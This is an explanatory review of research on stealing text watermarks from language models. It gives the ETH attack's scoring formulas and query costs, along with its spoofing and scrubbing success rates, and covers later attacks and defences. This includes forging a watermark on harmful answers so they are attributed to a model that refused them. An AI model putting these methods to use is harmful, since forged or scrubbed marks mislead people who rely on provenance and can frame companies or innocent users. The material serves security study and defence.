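# Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models: How Text Watermarks Can Be Forged and Removed

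## How a text watermark is added and detected

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers cannot see it, but the model's owner can detect it with a secret key and so recognise text the model wrote. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* is a 2024 paper by Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It claims that an attacker who can only send prompts to a watermarked model and read its answers can approximate the secret rules for under $50. The attacker can then put the watermark on text the model never wrote, or remove it from text the model did write. On average, each attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against watermarks that other researchers had considered safe.

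Hopes for watermarking were high when the claim was made. OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet had pledged in 2023 to watermark AI output, a US executive order had called for standards, and the EU's AI Act was about to require marking. Jovanović and colleagues knew of no language model in public use with a watermark, though Google's Gemini has since adopted one, SynthID-Text.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its vocabulary, the list of all tokens it can produce, typically has 50,000 entries or more. At each step the model processes the prompt and the text so far, and computes a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities,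 adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose only three tokens can follow "The weather today is": "sunny" with a score of 2, "cold" with 1 and "mild" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Any of the three makes a sensible sentence, so a watermark can make some of them more likely to be chosen.

### The green list and the red list

The watermarks in the ETH paper descend from a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) at the University of Maryland introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In the form that matters here, it adds a few operations to each step of writing:

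1. A hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled but repeatable number, converts the previous token into a number. Together with the secret key, this number seeds a pseudorandom number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary in two. A share γ (gamma), often a quarter or a half, goes on the green list and the rest goes on the red list.
3. The scheme adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token and leaves the red scores alone.
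4. Softmax and the random draw then proceed as usual.

The same previous token and key always produce the same split. The lists look arbitrary to an outsider, but the owner needs only the key and the text to rebuild them later.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight in the softmax by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "mild" is the only green word of the three, its probability rises from 9% to 42%, and "sunny" drops from 67% to 42%. The bias has much less effect when one token is already very likely. After "Barack", the token "Obama" may have a probability of 99%. If "Obama" is on the red list and a quarter of the remaining 1% is green, the same δ lowers its probability only to about 97%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the rule this way because forcing a different word there would spoil the sentence. As a result, predictable text, such as computer code or a passage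 the model has memorised, carries a weak watermark or none.

### Counting green tokens

To check a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the tokens that fall on it. It needs the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. A person writing without the key will still land on green about γ of the time, by luck. The z-score measures how far the count lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

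z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

When γ = 0.25, an ordinary text of L = 400 tokens will contain about 0.25 × 400 = 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) = √75, or 8.66. The owner chooses how many green tokens the detector must find to report a watermark. This threshold sets the false positive rate, the share of ordinary texts wrongly flagged as watermarked. A rate of one in a thousand corresponds to a z-score of 3.09, or about 127 green tokens. A rate of one in a million corresponds to a z-score of about 4.75, or about 142 green tokens, which is 15 more.

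Detectors need a low false positive rate when they check many texts. If a university checked 50,000 honest essays a year, a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag about 50 of them each year, while a detector with a rate of one in a million would flag about one every twenty years. Jovanović and colleagues criticize many earlier papers for evaluating watermarks at higher false positive rates or averaging over all rates, and they calibrate their own detectors to one in a thousand or less.

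Watermarked text usually exceeds these thresholds by a wide margin. One 36-token passage from Kirchenbauer and colleagues had 28 green tokens, compared with 9 expected by chance. The probability of such a result without a watermark is about 6 in 100 trillion. They also generated about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. These texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and a detector with a threshold of z = 4 caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed were predictable. In one, the model continued a sports article almost exactly as the original did, and the z-score was −1.13.

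Papers often report the z-score with a p-value, the probability that text written without the key would score at least as high. This is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Jovanović and colleagues print the formula as Φ(z), which would give heavily watermarked text a p-value near 1. The error does not affect their results, because the p-values they report match 1 − Φ(z). For example, their appendix gives a p-value of 0.20 for a text with a z-score of 0.84, whereas Φ(0.84) is 0.80.

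The formula also assumes that each token is an independent draw, which isn't true of real text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name twenty times gains twenty green tokens from a single chance assignment. In a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) found slightly more false positives than the formula predicts. Counting each repeated sequence once largely removed the gap, and the ETH experiments use the same correction. The normal approximation is also slightly inaccurate for short texts, where a false positive rate of one in a thousand requires a z-score closer to 4.

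### Five variants

The schemes that Jovanović and colleagues attacked differ mainly in their context size h, the number of preceding tokens that help determine the green list. "KGW" stands for Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Wen, the first three names on the Maryland papers.

- KGW-Hard (h = 1) forbids red tokens altogether. Detection becomes very easy, but the model cannot write "Obama" after "Barack" whenever the list rules it out, and the quality of the text suffers.
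- KGW-Soft (h = 1) is the scheme described above, in which δ favours green tokens without banning red ones.
- KGW2-Sum (h = 3) adds up the hash values of the three preceding tokens to seed the generator.
- SelfHash (h = 3), or KGW2-SelfHash in full, uses three preceding tokens and also the candidate token itself. The follow-up Maryland paper adopted it as its stronger scheme, and it is the main target of the ETH attack. (The Maryland authors include the candidate in their count and write h = 4 for the same design.)
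- Unigram (h = 0) ignores the context, so that the key alone fixes one green list for every position. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*.

### Spoofing and scrubbing

Spoofing means producing text that the detector attributes to a model that did not write it. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) warned that an attacker could damage a company's reputation by writing derogatory texts that the detector attributes to the company's model. Some watermarks also encode the identity of the customer who made the request, so an attacker could forge one to incriminate an innocent user. If forgeries became common, a positive result would be weak evidence of where a text came from.

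Scrubbing means rewriting watermarked text so that it keeps its meaning but the detector no longer finds the watermark. This harms those who rely on the detector, such as a teacher marking essays or a shopping site trying to keep out fake reviews. The attacker benefits from a powerful model while hiding that they used it.

### What researchers believed in early 2024

Jovanović and colleagues tested fairly optimistic beliefs about watermarks. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) had compared watermarks in the benchmark *Mark My Words* and judged them "nearly practical enough for real-world use". In their tests, the first Maryland scheme caused no perceivable loss of quality on natural-language tasks, and the detector needed fewer than 100 tokens to find the watermark. They rated its resistance to tampering as good only against simple changes to the text.

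Researchers rely on long texts to detect a watermark after paraphrasing. A person who rewrites a passage nearly always keeps some of its names, long words and stock phrases, and each sequence of tokens that survives keeps its share of the watermark. Over a long text, even a small surplus of green tokens adds up. If a paraphrase leaves 30% of the tokens green where chance would give 25%, then by the formula above the detector needs about 720 tokens to reach the one-in-a-thousand threshold and about 1,700 to reach one in a million.

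Experiments in the follow-up Maryland paper supported this reasoning. Kirchenbauer and colleagues paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages, with prizes for those who best removed the watermark while keeping the meaning. The detector could still find the watermark in the rewritten text, given about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Rewriting by GPT-3.5 and by Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, weakened the watermark less than the students' rewriting did.

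Some evidence, however, suggested that paraphrasing could hide a watermark from a detector. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran 300-token watermarked passages through a paraphraser several times, the share a detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. But they too thought watermarks might hold up better in longer texts, and left the question to later work. The usual view in early 2024 was therefore that a long watermarked text would withstand paraphrasing.

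The second belief was that SelfHash was safe from spoofing. The inventors of the green list knew from the start that an attacker could infer the lists without the key by collecting a model's output and counting which tokens follow which. They estimated that inferring every list this way takes a number of tokens equal to the vocabulary size raised to the power h + 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for a context of one, and about 6 billion billion for a context of three.

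The best-known earlier demonstration of spoofing attacked the easy case, a small model whose watermark used a one-token context. Sadasivan and colleagues queried the model a million times and estimated the green lists that follow 181 common English words. A person then wrote the forged text by hand, using a tool that suggested green words. No one had spoofed SelfHash under realistic conditions, and Jovanović and colleagues cite a survey by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, among the works that had treated SelfHash as safe.

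Zhao and colleagues conceded that an attacker could learn Unigram's single fixed list more easily than many changing ones. But they argued that a meaningful attack could still be surprisingly hard to build without access to the unwatermarked model, and that the owner could replace the list from time to time.

The third belief concerned context size. A longer context creates more distinct green lists for an attacker to learn, which makes spoofing harder, but it also makes the watermark more fragile. When five preceding tokens determine each list, changing one word can reshuffle the lists for the next five positions, so modest editing removes much of the signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore advised a context of only two or three tokens for the simplest version of their scheme. Zhao and colleagues dropped the context entirely in Unigram, which they proved to be twice as robust to edits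 as the original scheme.

On this view, a designer had to trade protection against spoofing for protection against scrubbing. KGW2-Sum was harder to spoof but easier to scrub, and Unigram was the reverse. SelfHash seemed to avoid part of this tradeoff. Its long context made the watermark's rules harder to infer, but each green list depended on only one token in that context and the candidate token itself, so many edits left the list unchanged.

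## Watermark stealing: learning the secret rules from the model's answers

The Maryland group estimated that an attacker would need billions of billions of tokens to learn every green list in SelfHash. But an attacker needs only a rough guess at the lists, and only for the word sequences that ordinary writing uses, because forged text passes the detector if it has clearly more green tokens than chance would give. Jovanović and colleagues call building this guess watermark stealing. It comes before any spoofing or scrubbing, and both attacks use the same stolen rules.

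### What the attacker knows

In the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do, a company offers a watermarked chat model and keeps the watermark key secret. The attacker can send prompts and read complete answers, as any customer could, but can't see the probabilities the model assigns to words.

The attacker also knows everything about how the scheme works, including its parameters, except the key. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything but the key is public. The assumption favours the attacker, since a company may keep its design secret. But the stealing method uses only part of this knowledge, because its formulas depend on the context size and on how the scheme combines tokens, but not on γ or δ.

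Finally, the attacker has their own unwatermarked language model, which is easy to get because open models are available. This model can be smaller than the company's and can split text into tokens differently. In many of the tests, the attacker used Mistral-7B, a small open model, against Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The attacker's access to the detector also varies. The attacker either has none or can submit texts and get a yes or no. Jovanović and colleagues leave out detectors that return the exact z-score, because an attacker could then change one token at a time and work out the green lists from the changes in the score. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used access to scores to forge the one-token-context watermark in 98% of attempts, with about three detector queries per token. Adding noise to the scores cut the success rate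 to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%.

The other condition is whether the attacker has base responses, meaning unwatermarked text from the company's model. A company that adds a watermark to an existing product may have years of older answers in circulation, and public collections of ChatGPT and Claude conversations already exist. An attacker without such text has to use answers from their own model, so some of the differences they measure come from differences between the two models rather than from the watermark.

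In the main tests, the attacker has no access to the detector or to base responses. This is the hardest setting for the attacker, and Jovanović and colleagues consider it the most realistic. An attack that works there should also work for anyone with more access. Adding base responses hardly changed the results.

### Turning word counts into scores

Stealing begins with a large batch of answers from the watermarked model. For SelfHash, the attacker slides a window of four tokens along each answer and counts how often each fourth token follows the three before it. The attacker's own model answers the same prompts, which gives matching counts for base text. For each token T and context, the attacker then divides one frequency by the other:

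r = (frequency of T after the context in watermarked text) / (frequency of T after the context in base text)

The ratio becomes a score between 0 and 1, which expresses the attacker's confidence that T is green in that context:

- score = 0, if r is below 1
- score = min(r, c) / c, if r is 1 or more

The constant c, which Jovanović and colleagues set to 2, caps the ratio so that a few freak values cannot dominate.

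Suppose that after some context the watermarked model writes "sunny" 3% of the time and the base model 2%. The ratio is 1.5 and the score is 0.75. If "cold" rises from 2% to 6%, its ratio of 3 is capped at 2 and it scores 1. If "mild" falls from 5% to 4%, its ratio is 0.8 and it scores 0.

This works because the watermark changes token probabilities substantially. The ETH experiments used γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, so the watermark multiplies each green token's weight by e⁴, or about 54.6. If green tokens held a quarter of the probability beforehand, the total weight grows from 1 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 54.6 = 14.4. A green token's probability therefore rises 3.8-fold (54.6 / 14.4), and a red token's falls to 7% of its former value. With unlimited data from the same model, the attacker could easily tell green tokens from red ones. Real ratios are much noisier, because the samples are small and the attacker's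 model may give the word "sunny" a lower probability than the company's model does.

### Why shorter contexts carry the signal

Small samples are the main obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token contexts. The attacker can ignore token order because it doesn't affect the result in these schemes, but about 21 trillion contexts remain. A batch of 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens each contains at most 24 million contexts. Most possible contexts never appear in it, and many of the rest appear only once or twice, too rarely for a meaningful ratio. In those cases the attacker sets the score to 0, which means that evidence is lacking and doesn't imply that the token is red.

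Shorter contexts are far more common. The word "weather" will turn up many times in the batch even if "the weather today" does not. Against KGW2-Sum this helps little, because a change to any of the three preceding tokens reshuffles the list. SelfHash works differently. To decide whether a candidate token Tₜ is green, it seeds the random number generator with

min{H(Tₜ₋₃), H(Tₜ₋₂), H(Tₜ₋₁), H(Tₜ)} · ξ · H(Tₜ)

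where H is the hash function and ξ is the secret key. Apart from the key, only two numbers matter: the smallest of the four hash values and the hash value of the candidate itself.

Suppose "the", "weather" and "today" have hash values of 40, 7 and 25, and the candidate "sunny" has 31. The smallest value is 7, from "weather". If the writer replaces "the" with "our", the seed stays the same unless "our" has a hash value below 7. So "sunny" keeps its colour in every context where "weather" has the smallest value, and the attacker can pool these contexts and count how often "sunny" appears soon after "weather". If the hash values are random, the candidate itself has the smallest value about one time in four. The context then has no effect, and the attacker can learn something from how often the candidate appears overall.

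The design that protects SelfHash from editing thus also helps the attacker. The attacker still has to work out which context token has the smallest hash value, and Jovanović and colleagues use a rule of thumb for this. For each pair of context tokens, the attacker computes scores for the whole vocabulary and compares them with the scores for each token alone. The scores for the token with the smaller hash value should be closer to the pair's scores, since that token has more influence on the list. If one token is the closer match when paired with each of the other two, the attacker uses its scores.

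The final score is a weighted average of three parts:

s* = [s(full context) + 0.5 · s(smallest-hash token) + 0.25 · s(no context)] / 1.75

If a token's full context is too rare to count, the first part of its score is 0. If the other two parts are 1 and 0.75, the combined score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.1875) / 1.75, or about 0.39. This gives the attacker moderate grounds to think the token is green, despite having no usable data on the exact phrase. If the full context were common enough to score 1, the combined score would be 0.96. For simpler watermarks, the attacker drops the parts that do not apply. For Unigram, which has one fixed list, the attacker needs only the score without context.

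Jovanović and colleagues ran the attack without the shorter contexts to measure their contribution. With 30,000 queries and a detector set to a false positive rate of one in a million, spoofing success fell from about 80% to below 50%. Common three-token phrases alone therefore provide a good part of the signal, but the attack is reliable only when it also exploits the minimum in SelfHash's seeding rule.

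### What the stealing costs

The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, or 0.14 cents per answer. This is an estimate of what a commercial provider would charge, since the targets were open Llama models. Success levelled off near 10,000 queries, which would cost about $14. Further runs with 10,000 queries each, against four different secret keys, gave success rates between 73% and 85%, so the main result did not depend on an unusually easy key.

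Once the attacker has paid for the initial queries, their own model can produce any number of forged texts without querying the company again. The stolen rules also work on new subjects. Jovanović and colleagues learned the rules using prompts from news-like web pages, then used them to forge creative writing, book reports and answers to harmful requests.

### Rotating the keys

One defence is to use several keys, so that the attacker's counts mix several sets of rules. The Maryland group had already calculated that changing keys at every token does not work well. With two keys and γ = 0.25, a token has a 1 − 0.75², or 44%, chance of being green under at least one of them. So many tokens in ordinary text then count as green that the watermark is hard to detect.

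Jovanović and colleagues tested a more practical version, in which the company picks one key from a small pool for each answer. With four keys, the attacker's 30,000 answers contain only about 7,500 per key. Spoofing still succeeded 68% of the time on creative-writing prompts and 73% on harmful ones. With three keys, the rates were 81% and 78%, almost the same as with two. The researchers suggest that the attacker's evidence is so sparse that different keys mostly affect different phrases and therefore seldom conflict.

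Pang and colleagues ran the same attack and got a very different result. Spoofing succeeded 91% of the time with one key, 13% with three, and almost never with more than seven. Their attacker collected 2.2 million tokens, perhaps a tenth as many as in the ETH experiments. Their watermark was also weaker (δ = 2) and used a one-token context. With such a short context, the same few phrases recur under every key, and the keys' rules conflict. That would fit the ETH explanation, but the cause is uncertain because neither group changed one factor at a time.

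Using several keys also makes the watermark easier to remove. Each key favours different words, so an attacker who asks the same question many times can average out these preferences and recover something close to the unwatermarked model. Pang and colleagues removed the watermark this way in 36% of attempts with three keys, and in more than 97% with more than seven. They judged three keys the best compromise and also advised companies to limit the number of queries per user.

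Later results for this defence are more promising. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) also proposes a random key for each query, but corrects the detector for the number of keys to keep the false positive rate fixed. The paper reports significantly fewer successful forgeries with known attacks. Each added key increases the computation needed for detection, though only slightly for text.

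### Other ways to steal a watermark

Two groups published related attacks around the same time as the ETH paper. Pang and colleagues mostly used attacks that don't require stealing the rules. Some exploited detectors or multiple keys. In another, they had GPT-4 change a word or two of genuine watermarked text to make it false, and the detector still flagged 94% of the altered texts as watermarked. This last attack needs only one query, but the forger has to start from text the model wrote, whereas the ETH attacker can forge an answer to any prompt.

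*Bypassing LLM Watermarks with Color-Aware Substitutions* (Wu and Chandrasekaran, 2024) uses stolen information only to remove watermarks. While rewriting a text, the attacker queries the watermarked model to find out which of two words it favours, and replaces green words with red ones. This requires no unwatermarked chat model, but every new text needs new queries.

The paper also explains why knowing the lists matters so much for long texts. A paraphrase written without knowing them leaves a surplus of green tokens, which adds up as the text gets longer. An attacker who deliberately picks red words can push the share of green tokens below γ, so that a longer text becomes less likely to trigger the detector. In practice, these swaps do not always work. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five stealing methods and found that this one removed the watermark from only 22%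 to 49% of passages.

*Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to get more out of the same answers by replacing the fixed weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with a choice at every step. The attacker keeps several sets of counts, each based on different positions in the context, and uses whichever seems most informative for the next word. With 2,000 watermarked texts, this attack matched the ETH method's results with 10,000, but it generated text about 1.6 times more slowly.

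The improvement matters most to an attacker who does not know the design. Zhang and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random forged text above a random ordinary one (0.5 is chance). For three of the six designs they tried, counts based on the correct position alone reached 0.99, better than the adaptive method. The average over all six designs represents an attacker who has to guess. On that average, the adaptive method scored 0.84, and weighting all the counts equally scored 0.77. Keeping the design secret therefore gives a company only limited protection.

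Other attacks work without counting tokens. *DITTO* (2025) trains a model on watermarked answers so that it picks up the watermark along with the style, and *RLSpoofer* (2026) uses the overall differences between watermarked and human text.

Li and colleagues also ran a small forgery test in four settings, with 100 texts in each. The detector accepted 0% to 1% of the ETH method's forgeries and 98% to 100% of those made with De-Mark, a later method that needs access to token probabilities. None of the four watermarks was SelfHash, all were weaker (δ = 2) than in the ETH experiments, and the methods had different amounts of data to learn from. The weaker watermark cannot fully explain the ETH method's poor result, because Pang and colleagues reached 91% with one key on a watermark with the same parameters as one of the four. The amount of text collected and the tuning of the attack are more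 likely causes, but no one has yet tested them separately.

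## Spoofing and scrubbing: forging and removing the mark

Jovanović and colleagues use the stolen score, s*, for both attacks. At each step of writing, the attacker's own model computes its logits as usual, and the attacker adjusts them before the random draw:

new logit = old logit + k · s*

For spoofing, the attacker makes the constant k positive, so the model favours tokens that are probably green and its text picks up the watermark. For scrubbing, the attacker makes k negative and applies the rule to a paraphrasing model, which then rewrites a watermarked text while avoiding tokens that are probably green.

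The company's watermark adds the same δ to every green token, whereas the attacker's bonus grows with the attacker's confidence. If k were 4, the bonus would multiply the softmax weight of a token with a score of 1 by 54.6, but that of a token with a score of 0.39 by only 4.8. A guess based on weak evidence therefore does little harm to the text. The attacker also discourages repeated phrases, because the detector counts each sequence of tokens only once.

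### What counts as a success

A forger could fool the detector with a meaningless string of green tokens, and a scrubber could remove any watermark by writing about something else. Jovanović and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the text also passes a quality test. For spoofing, GPT-4 rates each text from 1 to 10 on style, consistency and accuracy, and the average must be at least 6.5. For scrubbing, the rewritten text must score at least 0.7 on P-SP, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The detector's false positive rate is one in a thousand in both cases.

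The quality bar excludes some bad writing. A rant about people who pour milk before cereal scored 3.67 because it kept repeating "the most incredible thing". A comparison of day trips to Vancouver and Portland scored 5.67 because it never discussed Portland. But GPT-4's ratings could also be lenient. A forged email asking the city of Berkeley to refund a boring basketball camp scored 9 out of 10, despite a stray passage about the city's budget after the signature. Earlier studies had found such ratings a workable substitute for human preferences, but no human readers rated the texts in these experiments.

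### Forging the watermark

With Mistral-7B as the attacker's model, spoofing SelfHash succeeded 80% to 86% of the time across four settings, which paired each of two watermarked Llama models with either creative writing or book report prompts. There were 100 prompts of each kind, and the attacker wrote five texts per prompt, averaging about 450 tokens. With the detector set to a stricter false positive rate of one in a million, the success rate was still 64% to 79%.

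Three other attacker models had success rates between 55% and 95%. Gemma-2B, the smallest, had the lowest rate, 55% on book reports. That rate did not change with the stricter detector, and the model's forgeries typically had a very strong watermark, so its failures were mostly due to poor writing.

KGW2-Sum was the hardest watermark to forge. Attacks using Mistral-7B succeeded 54% to 77% of the time in the main tests, and those using other attacker models succeeded 22% to 58% of the time. This is expected because shorter contexts reveal little about its green lists. Even the lowest rate, 22%, is far above the 0.1% that ordinary text would reach by chance.

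An attacker with access to a detector can forge the watermark almost every time, even if the detector returns only yes or no. When the attacker could write five versions and use the detector to choose one, success against SelfHash rose to between 98% and 100%. This is about what we would expect if each attempt worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, since all five would then fail about once in 3,000 cases. Without a detector, the attacker can choose a version using their own estimate of its watermark, but this helped in some settings and hurt in others.

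The attacker can also add the watermark to an existing text. Jovanović and colleagues did this using the Dipper paraphraser with a positive k, with at least 74% success for SelfHash and KGW-Soft. Someone could use this to make a person's own essay look machine-written.

A model's safety training does not prevent such forgeries. The watermarked 13-billion-parameter Llama model refused all of the researchers' strongly harmful requests, while Mistral-7B refused only 4%. The attacker learned the watermark from harmless answers and had Mistral-7B answer the harmful requests with the forged watermark. This succeeded 87% of the time against the 13-billion-parameter model and 83% against a smaller watermarked model.

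A detector would thus attribute to the company's model a text that the model would have refused to write. The company could show that its model refuses the request today, but that would not prove it always had. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) considers forgery especially serious where people use watermarks to decide who is responsible for a text or whether a company has complied with a rule. However, the attacker needs a model that will answer harmful requests, and the other three attacker models generally refused.

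### Traces in forged text

The ETH group later found a weakness in its own attack. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) showed that forged texts differ statistically from genuine watermarked ones, even when both have the same z-score. A forger knows the colours of tokens only in phrases that appeared in the stolen answers, so forged text has more green tokens in common phrases than in rare ones. The real watermark uses the key, so it works equally well for both.

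To test a suspicious text, the company measures the correlation between the colour of each token and how common its phrase is in ordinary writing. The correlation for genuine text isn't exactly zero. Common phrases are often predictable, which leaves the watermark less room to change them, so they tend to have slightly fewer green tokens. The company corrects for this by giving its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text and letting it write a watermarked continuation for comparison. In its basic form, the test statistic is

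Z = (S₁ − S₂) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the correlations for the suspicious text and the comparison text, and n₁ and n₂ are their lengths in tokens. A value far from zero suggests forgery.

The test needs a lot of text. With a threshold that wrongly labels 1% of genuine texts as forged, it detected 38% of SelfHash forgeries by Mistral-7B at 500 tokens, 79% at 1,000 and all of them at 2,000. The test would therefore usually miss a single forgery of typical length, but an investigator can join several texts from the same source. In the main experiments, which used KGW2-Sum and versions of it with shorter contexts, the test detected more than 90% of forgeries at 3,000 tokens in every setting.

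Collecting more data did not help the forger much. In one experiment with a model trained on watermarked text, using nine times as much data reduced the share of forgeries caught from 94% to only 87%. Honest editing did not cause extra false alarms, even when a fifth of the text was human writing or when Dipper had paraphrased it.

Only the company can run the test, because it requires the secret key and the watermarked model. Outsiders would have to trust a company that may have good reason to disown an embarrassing text. Gloaguen and colleagues also do not guarantee that the test will work against future attacks, and they suspect that a forger who learned the green lists adaptively might avoid leaving these traces.

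The test was also not designed for forgeries made by changing a few words in a genuine watermarked text, where the key determined almost all the colours. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard*, propose a different watermark, which embeds two complementary signals so that the company can detect and trace such changes.

### Removing the watermark

Dipper alone can remove most watermarks reasonably well from texts under 400 tokens. Jovanović and colleagues therefore tested scrubbing on longer texts, averaging more than 1,000 tokens before paraphrasing and about 900 after. Against SelfHash, Dipper alone succeeded only 0% to 3% of the time, which supports the earlier belief that long texts withstand ordinary paraphrasing. With the stolen score, it succeeded 76% to 90% of the time.

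Other methods that didn't use stolen rules did better than Dipper alone but still usually failed. Paraphrasing with ChatGPT worked 16–20% of the time, and five rounds of Dipper worked 12–32% of the time. The stolen score also raised the success rate of Pegasus, another paraphraser, from 4–15% to 40–84%.

In one example, the watermarked model responded to a prompt for an epic based on a playground game with a story about children playing Capture the Flag in a park. The story had a z-score of 29.91. Dipper alone lowered this to 6.92, still far above the detection threshold. With the stolen score, Dipper produced a version with a z-score of 0.84, a level that about one in five ordinary texts would reach by chance. This version kept the rival armies, the potion of invisibility and the mysterious figure at the end, but changed some details, such as turning a burly boy with a thick brown beard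 into an older boy with grizzled hair and a wooden shield.

Scrubbing with the stolen score makes the text somewhat worse. KGW2-Sum gives a fairer comparison than SelfHash, because the reported averages cover only successful attacks, and Dipper alone usually removes the KGW2-Sum watermark but had almost no successes against SelfHash. On KGW2-Sum, adding the stolen score raised average perplexity from 4.7–6.5 to 7.1–9.1. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and it is often higher for less fluent writing. The similarity score fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.85–0.89, still well above the minimum of 0.7.

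When Jovanović and colleagues scrubbed KGW-Soft watermarks from texts, at least half ended up with clearly fewer green tokens than ordinary writing. A detector that also looked for suspiciously low counts might catch some of them, but the researchers did not test this.

### Weaker watermarks and other models

The main results come from fairly small models with a strong watermark (δ = 4), which leaves a clearer pattern for the attacker to learn. Neither the 7-billion- nor the 13-billion-parameter model was consistently easier to attack, but the experiments did not include a large commercial model.

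*DITTO*, the 2025 attack that trains a model on watermarked answers, suggests that a watermark's strength affects how easily it can be forged. Its tests used a watermark with δ = 3 and γ = 0.5. If green tokens start with half the probability, these settings make each one about 1.9 times as likely, compared with 3.8 times for the ETH settings calculated earlier. In these tests, the ETH method's forgeries passed a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand only 4% to 28% of the time. But the detector also missed the watermark in some genuine watermarked text, finding it 61% to 74% of the time.

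DITTO's own forgeries passed 51% to 97% of the time. To make them, the attacker trains a small model on 10,000 watermarked answers and compares its logits before and after training. The differences, averaged over many contexts, mostly reflect the watermark, and the attacker adds them to the logits of an untrained model. This takes more computing than counting words, and another attack, De-Mark, did better in two of the four settings. DITTO's pass rate fell to between 35% and 42% when the watermarked model came from a different family than the attacker's.

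### Is there still a trade-off?

Jovanović and colleagues argue that the supposed trade-off between protection against spoofing and protection against scrubbing does not hold, because an attacker who steals the watermark's rules can both spoof and scrub. The table shows the success rates of their attacks on four watermarks, using Mistral-7B for spoofing and Dipper for scrubbing. The spoofing figures cover creative-writing and harmful prompts.

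| Watermark | Spoofing with stolen rules | Scrubbing without stolen rules | Scrubbing with stolen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| KGW-Soft | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| KGW2-Sum | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

The argument is convincing for Unigram, KGW-Soft and SelfHash. Stolen rules take away most of their resistance to scrubbing. KGW2-Sum, however, still fits the old pattern, as it is both the hardest to spoof and the easiest to scrub. (The inventors of the stealing method expect that an attack designed for KGW2-Sum would do better.)

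The choice of watermark also matters against people who haven't stolen its rules, such as a student who runs an essay through a paraphraser. The paraphraser Dipper, used alone, almost never removes SelfHash but usually removes KGW2-Sum. SelfHash's protection against such users could disappear if someone who had stolen its rules offered scrubbing as a service.

Later experiments also found that a longer context makes a watermark harder to spoof but easier to scrub. Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, ran the ETH attack on watermarks that use the smallest hash value in the context, as SelfHash does. On creative-writing prompts, spoofing succeeded 98% of the time with a context of three tokens, 85% with four, 31% with five and 13% with six. After ChatGPT had paraphrased news-like texts, a detector with a 1% false positive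 rate found 83% of those with a three-token context but only 53% of those with a six-token context.

Shen and colleagues designed a watermark, SEEK, to avoid this drawback. It uses a context of six tokens but gives each token one of only six hash values, so several tokens in a context often share a value. It also divides the vocabulary into six parts and links each to one hash value. The green list for a part depends only on whether that part's hash value appears somewhere in the context. If two tokens in the context share that value, an editor has to replace both to change the list.

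In their tests, the ETH attack spoofed SEEK only 7% to 18% of the time, compared with 85% to 95% for the four-token watermark, which they treat as the closest match to SelfHash. Most of this improvement comes from the longer context, since the ordinary six-token watermark already reduced spoofing to between 10% and 31%. SEEK's main advantage over that watermark is that it survives paraphrasing better. After ChatGPT rewrote the texts, the detector found SEEK in 69% to 86%, compared with 50% to 60% for the ordinary six-token watermark. Heavier paraphrasing with Dipper lowered SEEK's figure to between 37% and 53%.

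Shen and colleagues tested scrubbing only with ordinary paraphrasers, not with ones that use stolen rules. The low spoofing rates suggest, but do not prove, that the attacker learned too little to help a paraphraser much. The researchers also tested spoofing only with existing attacks. An attack designed for SEEK might need much less data, because each token's colour depends only on whether one hash value is present in the context, so the attacker would have just two cases to learn for each token.

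## What a watermark found or missing can prove in the systems now in use

When Jovanović and colleagues published their attack in 2024, they knew of no company using a text watermark. By October of that year, Google had added one to Gemini. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would also have one, and it now lists 19 Claude models with a watermark. Both companies use versions of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind design that works differently from the green-list schemes in the ETH experiments.

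### The EU's marking rules

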